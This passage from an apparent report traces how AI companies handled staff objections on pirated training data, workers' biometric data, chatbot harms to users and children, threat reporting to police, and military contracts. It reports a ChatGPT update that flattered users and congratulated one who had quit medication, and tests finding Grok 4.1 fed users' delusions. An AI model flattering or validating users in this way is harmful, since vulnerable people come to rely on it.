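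Balaji also published an essay on the four factors that American courts consider in fair use cases: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the original's market. He gave most weight to purpose and market effect. He concluded that none of the factors seemed to favour ChatGPT, and that similar arguments could apply to many other AI products, according to passages reproduced by the blogger exde601e (2024). OpenAI replied that it trained on publicly available data, in line with fair use and established precedent.

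Balaji's argument about market harm was serious, though he was not a lawyer. Eight months later, Judge Chhabria took a similar view of the danger to writers, while Judge Alsup, in the same courthouse, rejected it.

We don't know whether Balaji raised his objection inside OpenAI before he left. He told the Times, "If you believe what I believe, you have to just leave the company" (also quoted in Fortune, 2024). That could mean he tried and failed to persuade his managers, or that he never thought it worth trying. A similar report would now belong on OpenAI's misconduct track because it would allege lawbreaking.

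He died in November 2024. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, a finding his parents dispute. According to Fortune (2025), he had been prepared to testify in the Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. Any account of what he told his managers would now have to come from former colleagues or OpenAI's records.

### An executive's resignation

Ed Newton-Rex had far more influence than Balaji. He ran the audio team at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. His team had trained its music generator on licensed recordings. He resigned in November 2023, soon after Stability told the US Copyright Office that it considered training on copyrighted work to be fair use.

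In his resignation statement, Newton-Rex said he had been unable to change the prevailing opinion at the company. He disagreed with Stability about the law, but also argued that the practice was wrong regardless of the law, because companies were using people's work without permission to make products that could compete with them. He later founded Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies AI models whose developers have obtained consent for their training data.

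His seniority let him avoid the practice in his own product, which an engineer could rarely do. It also got him a public reply from Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, but did not change the company's position. Mostaque called the subject an important discussion and pointed to the company's submission.

### Project Skippy

At xAI, workers objected to the use of their own faces as training data. In 2025 the company asked more than 200 workers to record their faces while talking to colleagues, so that its chatbot Grok could learn from their expressions, an effort it called Project Skippy. Tangermann's *Leaked Documents Show xAI Employees Were Alarmed*, which draws on documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that one worker asked, "Could my face be used to say something I never said?"

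Managers told staff the recordings would stay inside the company, and an engineer said employees' faces would never appear in a product. But the consent form gave xAI permanent access to the data, Mezha reports. *xAI reportedly forced employees to hand over biometric data* summarises a separate Wall Street Journal report, which found that the release forms also let xAI distribute workers' faces and voices worldwide. Some staff objected that people could make deepfakes of them, and some disliked the sexual tone of Ani, the companion xAI launched that July. According to the Journal, a company lawyer had told employees in April that they would need to provide the data, and xAI told objectors that providing it was a job requirement.

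A signed form may establish consent in law, but it doesn't show whether workers could freely refuse when their employer said the recording was part of the job. They could not easily raise that question through xAI's reporting channels, because the company's whistleblowing policy covered only lawbreaking.

In 2026 xAI sought more personal data from its staff, promising them $420 for their tax data to train Grok, but it had not paid them two months later, according to a Next Web story listed in the OECD's *xAI Delays Payment for Employee Tax Data Used in Grok AI Training* (2026). Paying staff would make the exchange fairer than Project Skippy, provided they could refuse.

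### How an objection becomes a legal risk

An engineer who writes to her manager that the training set contains pirated books, and that the company should delete them, could increase what the company owes if the authors later sue. Her message helps to show that the company knew the books were pirated, and American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful copyright infringement, five times the normal maximum.

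A careful company lawyer will therefore want to hear about the concern early, and may ask staff not to discuss it in ordinary chats. The lawyer then has to work out whether a court would hold the company liable, how much it might have to pay and how to reduce the risk. The engineer had asked whether the company should use the books at all, and that question can be dropped without anyone forbidding it. If the lawyers advise that the risk is acceptable, a product manager under pressure to launch may take their advice as permission.

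*Meta AI Used 'Astonishing' Load Of Pirated Works, Writers Say* (Konnath, 2025) reports that Meta staff repeatedly discussed the downloading with lawyers. In a June 2024 document examined in the court's *Discovery Order* (2025), an employee who was not a lawyer handed an entry over to lawyers by changing its status to "LEGAL_REVIEW". Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ruled that Meta could hide its lawyers' advice in the document but had to reveal that employee's notes, because the employee was only carrying out a compliance policy.

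### What legal privilege hides

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if they were made to get or give legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, so Meta still had to reveal that it had downloaded LibGen. But privilege can hide why a company made a decision and what warnings it received. In *Kadrey et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a letter to the court from both sides, the authors' lawyers complained that Meta had redacted or withheld almost 2,000 documents between early October and mid-December 2024.

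Privilege does not apply when a client uses a lawyer to further a crime or fraud. In *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge*, Chhabria (2025) agreed in February 2025 to read the disputed Meta documents in private. *Meta win* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that he saw no evidence that the company had used its lawyers to facilitate a crime. According to the US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a trial judge in an unrelated case against Meta in Washington read this crime-fraud exception more broadly, and an appeals court declined to intervene in July 2026.

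The privilege belongs to the company, so an employee normally cannot waive it. Tim Dettmers, who worked part-time for Meta, had discussed the company's legal advice on the chat platform Discord with members of EleutherAI, an open AI research group. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), Hixson ruled that Dettmers had no authority to waive Meta's privilege and ordered the authors to return or destroy the messages. If an employee thinks her company has ignored its own lawyers, the law may protect her when she reports the facts to an agency, but she normally has no right to share the lawyers' warning, even though it might be her best evidence.

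Legal privilege can keep outsiders from learning why a lab deleted training data. In 2022, before any author had sued, OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2, two training datasets made from LibGen copies of books. It said these were the only training datasets it had ever deleted, according to LegalReader. OpenAI first said it had deleted them because it no longer used them. When the authors suing it asked for more detail, it said its reasons were privileged, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

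In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that she thought the messages could help show wilful infringement. She held that the company had lost attorney-client privilege by changing its position, but did not find that the crime-fraud exception applied, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney client privilege* (2025). OpenAI (2025) objected to the order.

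At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein called OpenAI's wavering "not a good look", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports. But in February he reversed Wang's order. He found that OpenAI had not disclosed any privileged material or changed its position on whether the legal advice was privileged, according to MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026).

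Someone at OpenAI may have persuaded the company not to keep stolen books. Or perhaps the lawyers were worried about a lawsuit, or the files really were just taking up space. Legal privilege can hide successful objections as easily as ignored ones, so other employees may never learn that speaking up worked.

### The case for asking the lawyers

It makes sense to send concern B to lawyers, because an engineer can recognise a pirate library but probably can't judge whether training on it is fair use. Even specialists found that hard. Lee (2025), a law professor, told senators in July 2025 that 44 copyright suits against AI companies were pending in the United States, and he quoted a judge in an AI case who had written that "these questions are hard".

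Meta made a similar argument in its joint letter with the authors, saying that no court had yet ruled on the conduct at issue, so asking lawyers about it showed "conscientiousness, not criminality". Privilege also makes people more willing to be honest. Without it, Bashlykov's managers might have told him not to put his question about uploading in writing, and the lawyers might never have heard it.

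Legal concerns can also change what a company does, because executives who are unmoved by an appeal to fairness may still respond to a warning that they could owe billions. Anthropic started buying books for legal reasons, whereas Meta trained on LibGen in 2023 despite ethical objections there the year before.

But this depends on how strong the legal threat is. While the law was unsettled, Meta's lawyers could only estimate the chance of losing, and executives could accept that risk to keep up with competitors. Once a court has declared a practice lawful, lawyers have little reason to keep raising it. Someone would still need to answer Newton-Rex's question of whether a company should use people's work without asking them, and none of these companies is known to have assigned anyone to answer it.

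## What happened when staff warned of harm to users and society?

Unlike an engineer who finds pirated books and can cite copyright law, staff who warn about a lawful product's effects on people often have no rule to cite. They are closer to the researcher with concern C, who sees lonely users becoming dependent on a companion feature. In the best-documented cases, managers or executives made the decision, and the public record does not show a safety committee considering the objection. Some of the companies later changed course, mostly after the harm or the criticism had become public.

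| Company | What staff warned about | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020 | Dangers of large language models | Research managers | Timnit Gebru left, and the paper came out anyway |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users | Unnamed managers, relying on user metrics | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | A user who described gun violence | Management, but which managers is in dispute | OpenAI banned the user and did not tell the police |
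| OpenAI, 2025–26 | Erotic conversations in ChatGPT | Executives | OpenAI shelved the feature |
| Meta, 2024–25 | Romantic chatbots and children | Zuckerberg and several departments | Meta removed the rules after a journalist asked about them |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Pressure on economic research | In dispute | At least two researchers left |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Executives | Zoë Hitzig resigned and the advertising went ahead |

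Much of what we know comes from anonymous sources and from lawsuits that no court has yet decided.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned that training the models used a lot of energy, that the models could repeat the prejudices in their training text, and that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. Google's researchers need internal approval to publish, and managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

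Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they objected to, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues about the company's record on diversity. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google AI, said she and her co-authors had submitted the paper a day before their deadline, although review needed two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

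Google and Gebru agree that Google wanted the paper withdrawn and that Gebru set conditions. They disagree about whether her message amounted to a resignation and whether Google's objections to the paper were sincere. But even a fair publication review could only have settled whether the paper was good enough to publish under Google's name. If Gebru was right about the models, someone at Google needed to decide what to do about them, and no one was responsible for that decision under the publication review process.

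### ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI's own researchers came close to raising concern C. In late 2024 they worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how ChatGPT affected people's emotional wellbeing. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot every day for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, because people who are already struggling may talk to a chatbot more.

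The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT nudge people to take a break during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told the Times that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had suffered.

Nobody had to overrule the researchers because, as far as we know, they had no formal way to complain and the product team had no duty to answer them. Their doubts about how hard to push also fit research on silence at work, which has found that people hold back when they lack solid data or expect nothing to change.

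In spring 2025, OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, raised a related problem with a planned update that staff called HH. The team tried the update and thought it felt wrong because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. They set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. But the update did well on the company's performance metrics, and OpenAI gave these more weight, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the Times investigation.

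OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation first published in The Observer, reports that when one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, the chatbot congratulated them for taking control. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

In its account of the episode that May, OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. It had launched the model anyway because users in trials liked it, and the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. OpenAI said launching was the wrong decision and promised to treat personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement.

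That change is the clearest improvement in any of these cases, because it gives teams like Model Behavior some power to delay a release. Like the ethics workers in the study by Ali and colleagues, the Model Behavior team could rarely produce numbers to set against the product team's. But the change came only after the public had seen the flattery. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back "presented risks", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI is having a mental health crisis*. Krueger thought the company had foreseen some of the harm.

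### Ryan Beiermeister and adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, a feature that staff and journalists came to call "adult mode". The American Bazaar reports that Fidji Simo, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, also spoke to reporters about the plan.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed ChatGPT's adult mode. The Wall Street Journal's sources said she was worried about harm to users and doubted that OpenAI could keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister told the Journal that the discrimination allegation was "absolutely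 false", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports.

Nobody has published evidence that settles why OpenAI dismissed her. She could have both opposed the product and mistreated a colleague, or OpenAI could have used the complaint about her conduct to remove a critic. The timing makes people suspicious, but it fits either explanation. OpenAI has also dismissed researchers who worked on catastrophic risk, so her case is little evidence of whether the subject of her objection affected the decision.

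OpenAI's 2024 policy still applied for most of the time that Beiermeister was arguing against adult mode. The policy called for an investigation of the accusation against her, but it would have sent her own objection back to the teams responsible for the subject. As head of product policy, she was already one of the people who should have received such objections. If Altman and Simo disagreed with her, the policy did not require anyone else to consider the question.

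The law might not have helped her either. California law might protect a warning that adult mode would illegally expose children to sexual material, but it would not protect a warning that the feature would be bad for lonely adults. In the second case, a court might never consider whether OpenAI's stated reason was the real one.

OpenAI also has outside advisers on users' mental health, the eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. One member told The Observer that the council had explicitly opposed adult mode, and a second source close to the council confirmed it. OpenAI initially decided to go ahead. The council member found this frustrating but accepted that members had agreed to give advice that the company could ignore. The member also said the council dealt only with people at OpenAI who already recognised the problems, and had no idea what the rest of the company thought.

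In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. By then employees were arguing that pornography contradicted the company's mission, and investors worried that it would put off business customers and attract regulators. OpenAI was also cutting back its consumer projects before a planned stock market listing, and said it wanted to focus on higher priorities. The Pulitzer Center investigation concludes that the council's objection was not enough on its own to stop the feature. That seems right, since OpenAI had already heard the objection and carried on, but we can't tell how much the staff's arguments contributed to the decision.

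OpenAI says it still believes in "treating adults like adults". The principle is reasonable because erotic writing is legal and a panel of health experts has no special authority over what adults may read. But it doesn't address the worry about teenagers. A lab could test how often its age checks mistake a child for an adult, and refuse to launch until the error rate fell below a set level, as it does for weapons knowledge. There is no public sign that OpenAI set such a condition, or that its Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee considered the feature.

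### The debate before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a young woman in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. At least one urged OpenAI's leaders to do so. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company, because it judged that her activity did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat.

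She opened a second account. In February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. The company says it discovered the second account only after the attack.

Accounts conflict over who decided in June 2025 not to contact the police. The Decoder attributes the decision to management. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), the staff debated the question and made the decision themselves. The difference matters for judging this route for raising concerns, because either the staff who wanted to call the police lost an argument among colleagues, or executives overrode the people who had read the chats.

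In thirty complaints from September 2026, victims and their families make the more serious allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled company investigators who had found a credible threat and recommended telling the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, handles public relations and government policy. One complaint claims "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. This legal phrase means that the plaintiff believes the claim but cannot yet prove it.

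Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations played any part. In the statement quoted by Bond, he did not say who made the decision. The internal messages may come out in the lawsuits, unless OpenAI's lawyers can claim privilege over them.

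Under OpenAI's current policy, an employee who thought the decision was wrong could ask Compliance to review it. If the lawsuits are correct that a public relations team made the decision, a review of who decided was needed, because such a team is a poor judge of whether someone is dangerous. But if trained investigators and lawyers considered the chats and applied the company's criteria, Compliance would probably have found nothing wrong, even though the criteria themselves were the problem. The review also has no deadline, so it is poorly suited to cases where someone may be about to commit a crime.

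OpenAI had reason to be cautious about reporting users to the police. Many people write about violence without intending any, and a company that reported them all would send armed police to the homes of novelists and angry teenagers. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues that the police should decide whether a threat is credible, according to SFist's *ChatGPT has now been used in two high profile violent attacks* (2026). The Tumbler Ridge case supports his argument, because local police had already visited the woman's home over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's staff could not have known this, and the police did not know what she had told ChatGPT.

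OpenAI changed its rules within weeks of the shooting. In a late-February letter to Canada's AI minister, it said it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, would bring in mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, and would set up a direct contact with Canadian police. It said it would have referred the account under the new rules. The company's public language also became firmer. In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said the company "may refer" a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm. By April 2026, the company was saying that it notifies the police when a risk is imminent and credible.

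Altman apologised to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. In its new criteria, OpenAI comes close to conceding that the employees who wanted to call the police were right, but it has not said whether staff who disagree with a future decision can have someone more senior urgently reconsider it.

None of this fell within OpenAI's official safety scope, and eight deaths are far below the threshold in California's law on catastrophic risk. If an employee had protested in June 2025, they would have been objecting to a decision that probably broke no law and involved a danger that no safety framework measured.

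### The people who read the chats

The staff who debated the Tumbler Ridge account saw it because software had flagged it for human review. OpenAI says a small team that knows its usage policies reviews threats to other people and can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to examine. A woman called Sarah, who used to do this kind of work, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

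Reviewers struggle because of the number of users they would have to assess. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company warned that the estimate was uncertain, and its wellbeing council did not know how the company had reached it. If each reviewer could assess 100 of those people a day, five days a week, OpenAI would need more than 1,000 reviewers to assess that group alone each week.

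Reviewers who want to warn about harm are in a frustrating position. They may know better than anyone how the product affects its most vulnerable users, but the powers OpenAI describes, such as banning a violent user, apply to individual accounts. To make the chatbot less likely to agree with delusions, a reviewer would have to persuade the people who train it, just as the safety researchers had to persuade the product team about breaks.

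Some of the reviewers' hardest cases also involve policies they did not choose. In 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer people at risk of self-harm to the police, to respect their privacy. Many psychiatrists might agree, because an unexpected police visit can make a crisis worse. But a reviewer who thought the policy was leading to deaths would have a concern about a lawful company decision.

### Meta's chatbot rules

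In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The permission was in *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined what chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training the products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards (Reuters, quoted in Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*).

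Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. According to Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations*, the company said that its policies prohibited sexualised content about children and that the document contained hundreds of examples and notes separate from those policies. It also said that including the passage was an error. Senator Ed Markey, who had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, replied that it was "inexplicable" that this had ever happened (*Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*).

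Meta's explanation could be partly true. People who approve a 200-page document may not read every example in it, and nobody has shown that the chief ethicist or anyone else knowingly endorsed this one. But either the reviewers missed the passage, which makes their approval a weak safeguard, or three departments and an ethicist read it and accepted something that most parents would find appalling.

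Reuters did not report at the time whether anyone at Meta had objected to the passage. But staff had warned about closely related plans. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees in several departments thought the company was failing to protect minors from sexual conversations with its chatbots. Meta said the newspaper's tests were unrepresentative, but it tightened some controls.

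In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal Meta messages from early 2024 that came from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. In them, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, argued against offering adults romantic AI characters presented as under 18. Sinha did not consider such a product "advisable or defensible", and Meta's global head of safety, Antigone Davis, agreed. According to notes of a February 2024 meeting, Mark Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules on companions than staff had proposed. According to another message, he wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a misleading picture.

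These warnings reached the top of Meta, which can't be shown for most of the objectors' warnings at OpenAI. They came from senior staff responsible for protecting children and concerned a well-known risk. According to the state's evidence, Zuckerberg heard the arguments and still preferred looser rules. No public document shows that Meta's board discussed the matter or that the company punished Sinha or Davis for what they wrote.

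Meta's approvals also show a limit of reviews like OpenAI's. If a junior employee had noticed the passage about children and asked a compliance team whether the right people had approved it, the answer would have been yes. She would have needed someone with the authority to ask whether the rule was acceptable and to remove it if it wasn't.

Former xAI employees told The Verge in February 2026 that the chief executive, Elon Musk, was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged", and that colleagues had become disillusioned with the company's disregard for safety, the Pulitzer Center investigation notes. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher, tested five chatbots with a simulated user who became steadily more delusional, and found Grok 4.1 the most dangerous. This supports the employees' worry about the product, though it does not confirm what they said about Musk's intentions. Since xAI's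 whistleblowing policy covered only lawbreaking, they had no obvious way to object except to Musk's own managers.

### Economic research at OpenAI

In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

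Kwon answered in an internal memo that he didn't want OpenAI to avoid difficult subjects, but he argued that a company that releases AI should also take responsibility for solving the problems it causes. OpenAI said its economists did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption.

As in the dispute over Gebru's paper, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish research that could hurt its business. Everyone agrees that Google's managers tried to withdraw a particular paper, but nobody has publicly identified a finding that OpenAI suppressed. The economists may simply have disagreed with their managers about which questions deserved attention. Or they may have learned which results would be unwelcome and stopped pursuing them, in which case there would be no rejected paper to find.

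An OpenAI event page describes a member of the Global Affairs team whose work includes supporting the company's economic research. Global Affairs also manages the company's relations with governments and the public, so it has reasons to prefer studies that show AI helping workers. Its supporting role is not evidence of interference, but a research team that answered to someone without that interest would be easier to trust.

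If an economist believed OpenAI was hiding evidence of job losses, it is unclear where they could report it. The company's definition of a safety concern refers to harm from products, models and services, which does not clearly cover a missing study. An ordinary decision not to study something would not break any rule either.

### Zoë Hitzig and advertising

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026, when the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay explaining her decision, she argued that people tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts because they believe it has no agenda, and that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what they reveal.

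Hitzig did not consider advertising immoral in itself. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from the chatbot's answers and not let them influence those answers. She expected the first advertisements to honour these promises but feared that revenue targets would weaken them later, as she thought had happened at Facebook. She suggested that businesses which profit from AI could subsidise free access for everyone else, or that independent bodies could have binding power over how the company uses people's conversations.

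This objection is harder to handle than the one about flattery because it predicts what a company will do under pressure in future years. No investigator could find a breach, and no test could have measured the harm before the advertisements appeared. Advertising can also pay for a service that poorer users could not otherwise afford, which gives OpenAI an answer to the objection. A review could still have helped, for example by asking the company to write down which promises it would not change without outside approval.

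Hitzig resigned about four weeks after OpenAI published its broader policy on raising concerns. She does not say in her essay whether she used it. OpenAI's leaders had made the decision to introduce advertising, so she may have expected a review to find that the right people had decided. Leaving gave her a national audience, but as Hirschman's theory suggests, it also meant that OpenAI lost the chance to hear her object to the next version of the advertising. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week.

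### Advice without a veto

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics and reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, left by August 2026, less than a year after joining, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. Nobody has linked her departure to a disagreement. But a company with hundreds of millions of users has too much ethics work for one person, and the public record does not show that she could delay a launch.

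OpenAI has also been moving safety work closer to the researchers and engineers who build its models. This could help with a problem like HH, because someone who works on the model every day can object before the company sets a launch date. But that person may depend on the product's managers for promotion. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a familiar pattern at technology companies, in which management breaks up a team of internal critics and announces that their work is now everyone's responsibility.

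Safety committees are absent from these cases partly because most of the objections at OpenAI came before January 2026, when the company's policy first allowed Compliance to escalate such concerns to them. The next dispute over a feature like adult mode will be a better test of the procedure if someone uses it and OpenAI reveals what happened.

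## What happened when staff objected to military and surveillance uses?

In 2018, Google employees persuaded the company to give up a Pentagon contract and promise not to build AI weapons. They have lost most of the arguments since. Google withdrew the promise in 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. Anthropic refused similar terms, but there the chief executive himself objected.

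A reporting channel is useful when someone has broken a rule or when a decision-maker lacks information. Neither is usually true of a military contract, because the sale is lawful and senior executives approved it. OpenAI's Compliance team, for example, would probably find that the right people had approved the company's Pentagon contract. An employee might still think that OpenAI shouldn't help an army choose targets, but no compliance officer has the authority to settle that disagreement. The channel would be more useful to someone who knew that a customer was ignoring the contract's limits, or that the model misidentified people in tests.

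### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In April 2018 Google staff sent their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a petition saying that Google should not be "in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the company's Maven contract and to rule out ever building warfare technology. About 4,000 people signed it, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google Cloud told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

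Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles. The company promised not to design or deploy AI "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (quoted in Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests*, 2026). Google also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, and any technology whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training, so the petitioners got less than they had asked for.

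The Google employees who objected had several advantages. The Maven contract was small, reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, and was coming up for renewal, so Google could leave without breaking its agreement. The resignations also made the threat of further departures credible. Hirschman's theory of exit and voice suggests that such a threat should make executives listen. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

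The pledge also gave later objectors a rule to cite. If they thought a new contract involved weapons, they could say that Google was breaking its own published policy, which is the kind of claim that can be investigated through a reporting channel.

### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus in 2021, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Breese (2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. An executive who agreed with the objectors would therefore have had to break the contract to stop or restrict service. Google has said that the project is not meant for secret or highly sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. Leaked training materials showed that Google's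 full range of cloud AI tools was available to Israeli ministries, including the Ministry of Defense.

An employee named Skaf tried to use the new rule. According to her later lawsuit, quoted by Reason, she asked around the time of the award whether Nimbus complied with the AI Principles, and Google "informally flagged" her but did not officially reprimand her. In October 2021, more than 90 Google workers and 300 Amazon workers signed a letter against the project. All signed anonymously "because we fear retaliation", according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*.

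After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and Israel went to war in Gaza, the objections often ended up with the team that moderates Google's internal forums, which told staff to avoid discussing the conflict. Skaf alleges that the team left up a post saying "Israel will prevail", apparently because it predated the guidance, but removed her post saying "Palestine will prevail" and temporarily banned her from a messaging platform. Google did have a reason to moderate the forums, since colleagues had accused Skaf of supporting terrorists and she herself had asked the moderators to remove such posts. But the moderators' job was to decide whether messages were disruptive, and nobody had asked them to decide whether Nimbus broke the AI Principles.

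On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York, Sunnyvale and Seattle to demand that the company cancel Nimbus. Google fired 28 people the next day and more in the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. The company said everyone it fired had taken part in disruptive activity inside its buildings, while the organisers said some were only bystanders. Skaf, who helped plan the protest, lost her job on 17 April. In July 2026 a federal judge allowed part of her retaliation lawsuit to proceed and dismissed the rest.

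The sit-ins did not end Nimbus. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts and set up a body to prevent military uses in future. Three months later, Time reported that they had received no meaningful response.

### The end of the pledge and the tribunal claim

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance from the AI Principles. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and senior Google executive James Manyika cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The new principles call for appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but do not rule out any category of product. Employees who object to an AI weapon must now show that the oversight is inadequate or the use is unlawful, which is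 much harder than showing that Google broke a ban.

One DeepMind engineer helped organise a petition to restore the pledge, and several hundred colleagues signed it. He also questioned Google's work for the Israeli military in emails, forums and flyers. Foxglove, a campaign group that supports him, says in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) that human resources staff gave him the strong impression that he should not criticise the change to the principles or link Google to the war. He distributed more flyers and posters, and Google dismissed him. Computer Weekly dates the dismissal to September 2025, and Foxglove dates it to October.

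The engineer, who has not made his name public, brought a claim in a British employment tribunal for unfair dismissal, belief discrimination and mistreatment for whistleblowing, according to news reports in May 2026. Google said his account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with company policies. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026.

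In his whistleblowing claim, the engineer argues that he was warning colleagues and managers that Google was failing in a legal duty to prevent genocide. Israel denies committing genocide, and Google could reply that international law places the duty to prevent it mainly on states. But British whistleblowing law protects workers whose belief was reasonable, even if mistaken, and it covers wrongdoing abroad. The discrimination claim may depend on whether Google dismissed him for believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes or for the way he campaigned at work. If he wins that claim, British employees with strong enough moral convictions would have some protection even if they could not point to a broken law.

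### Anthropic's refusal

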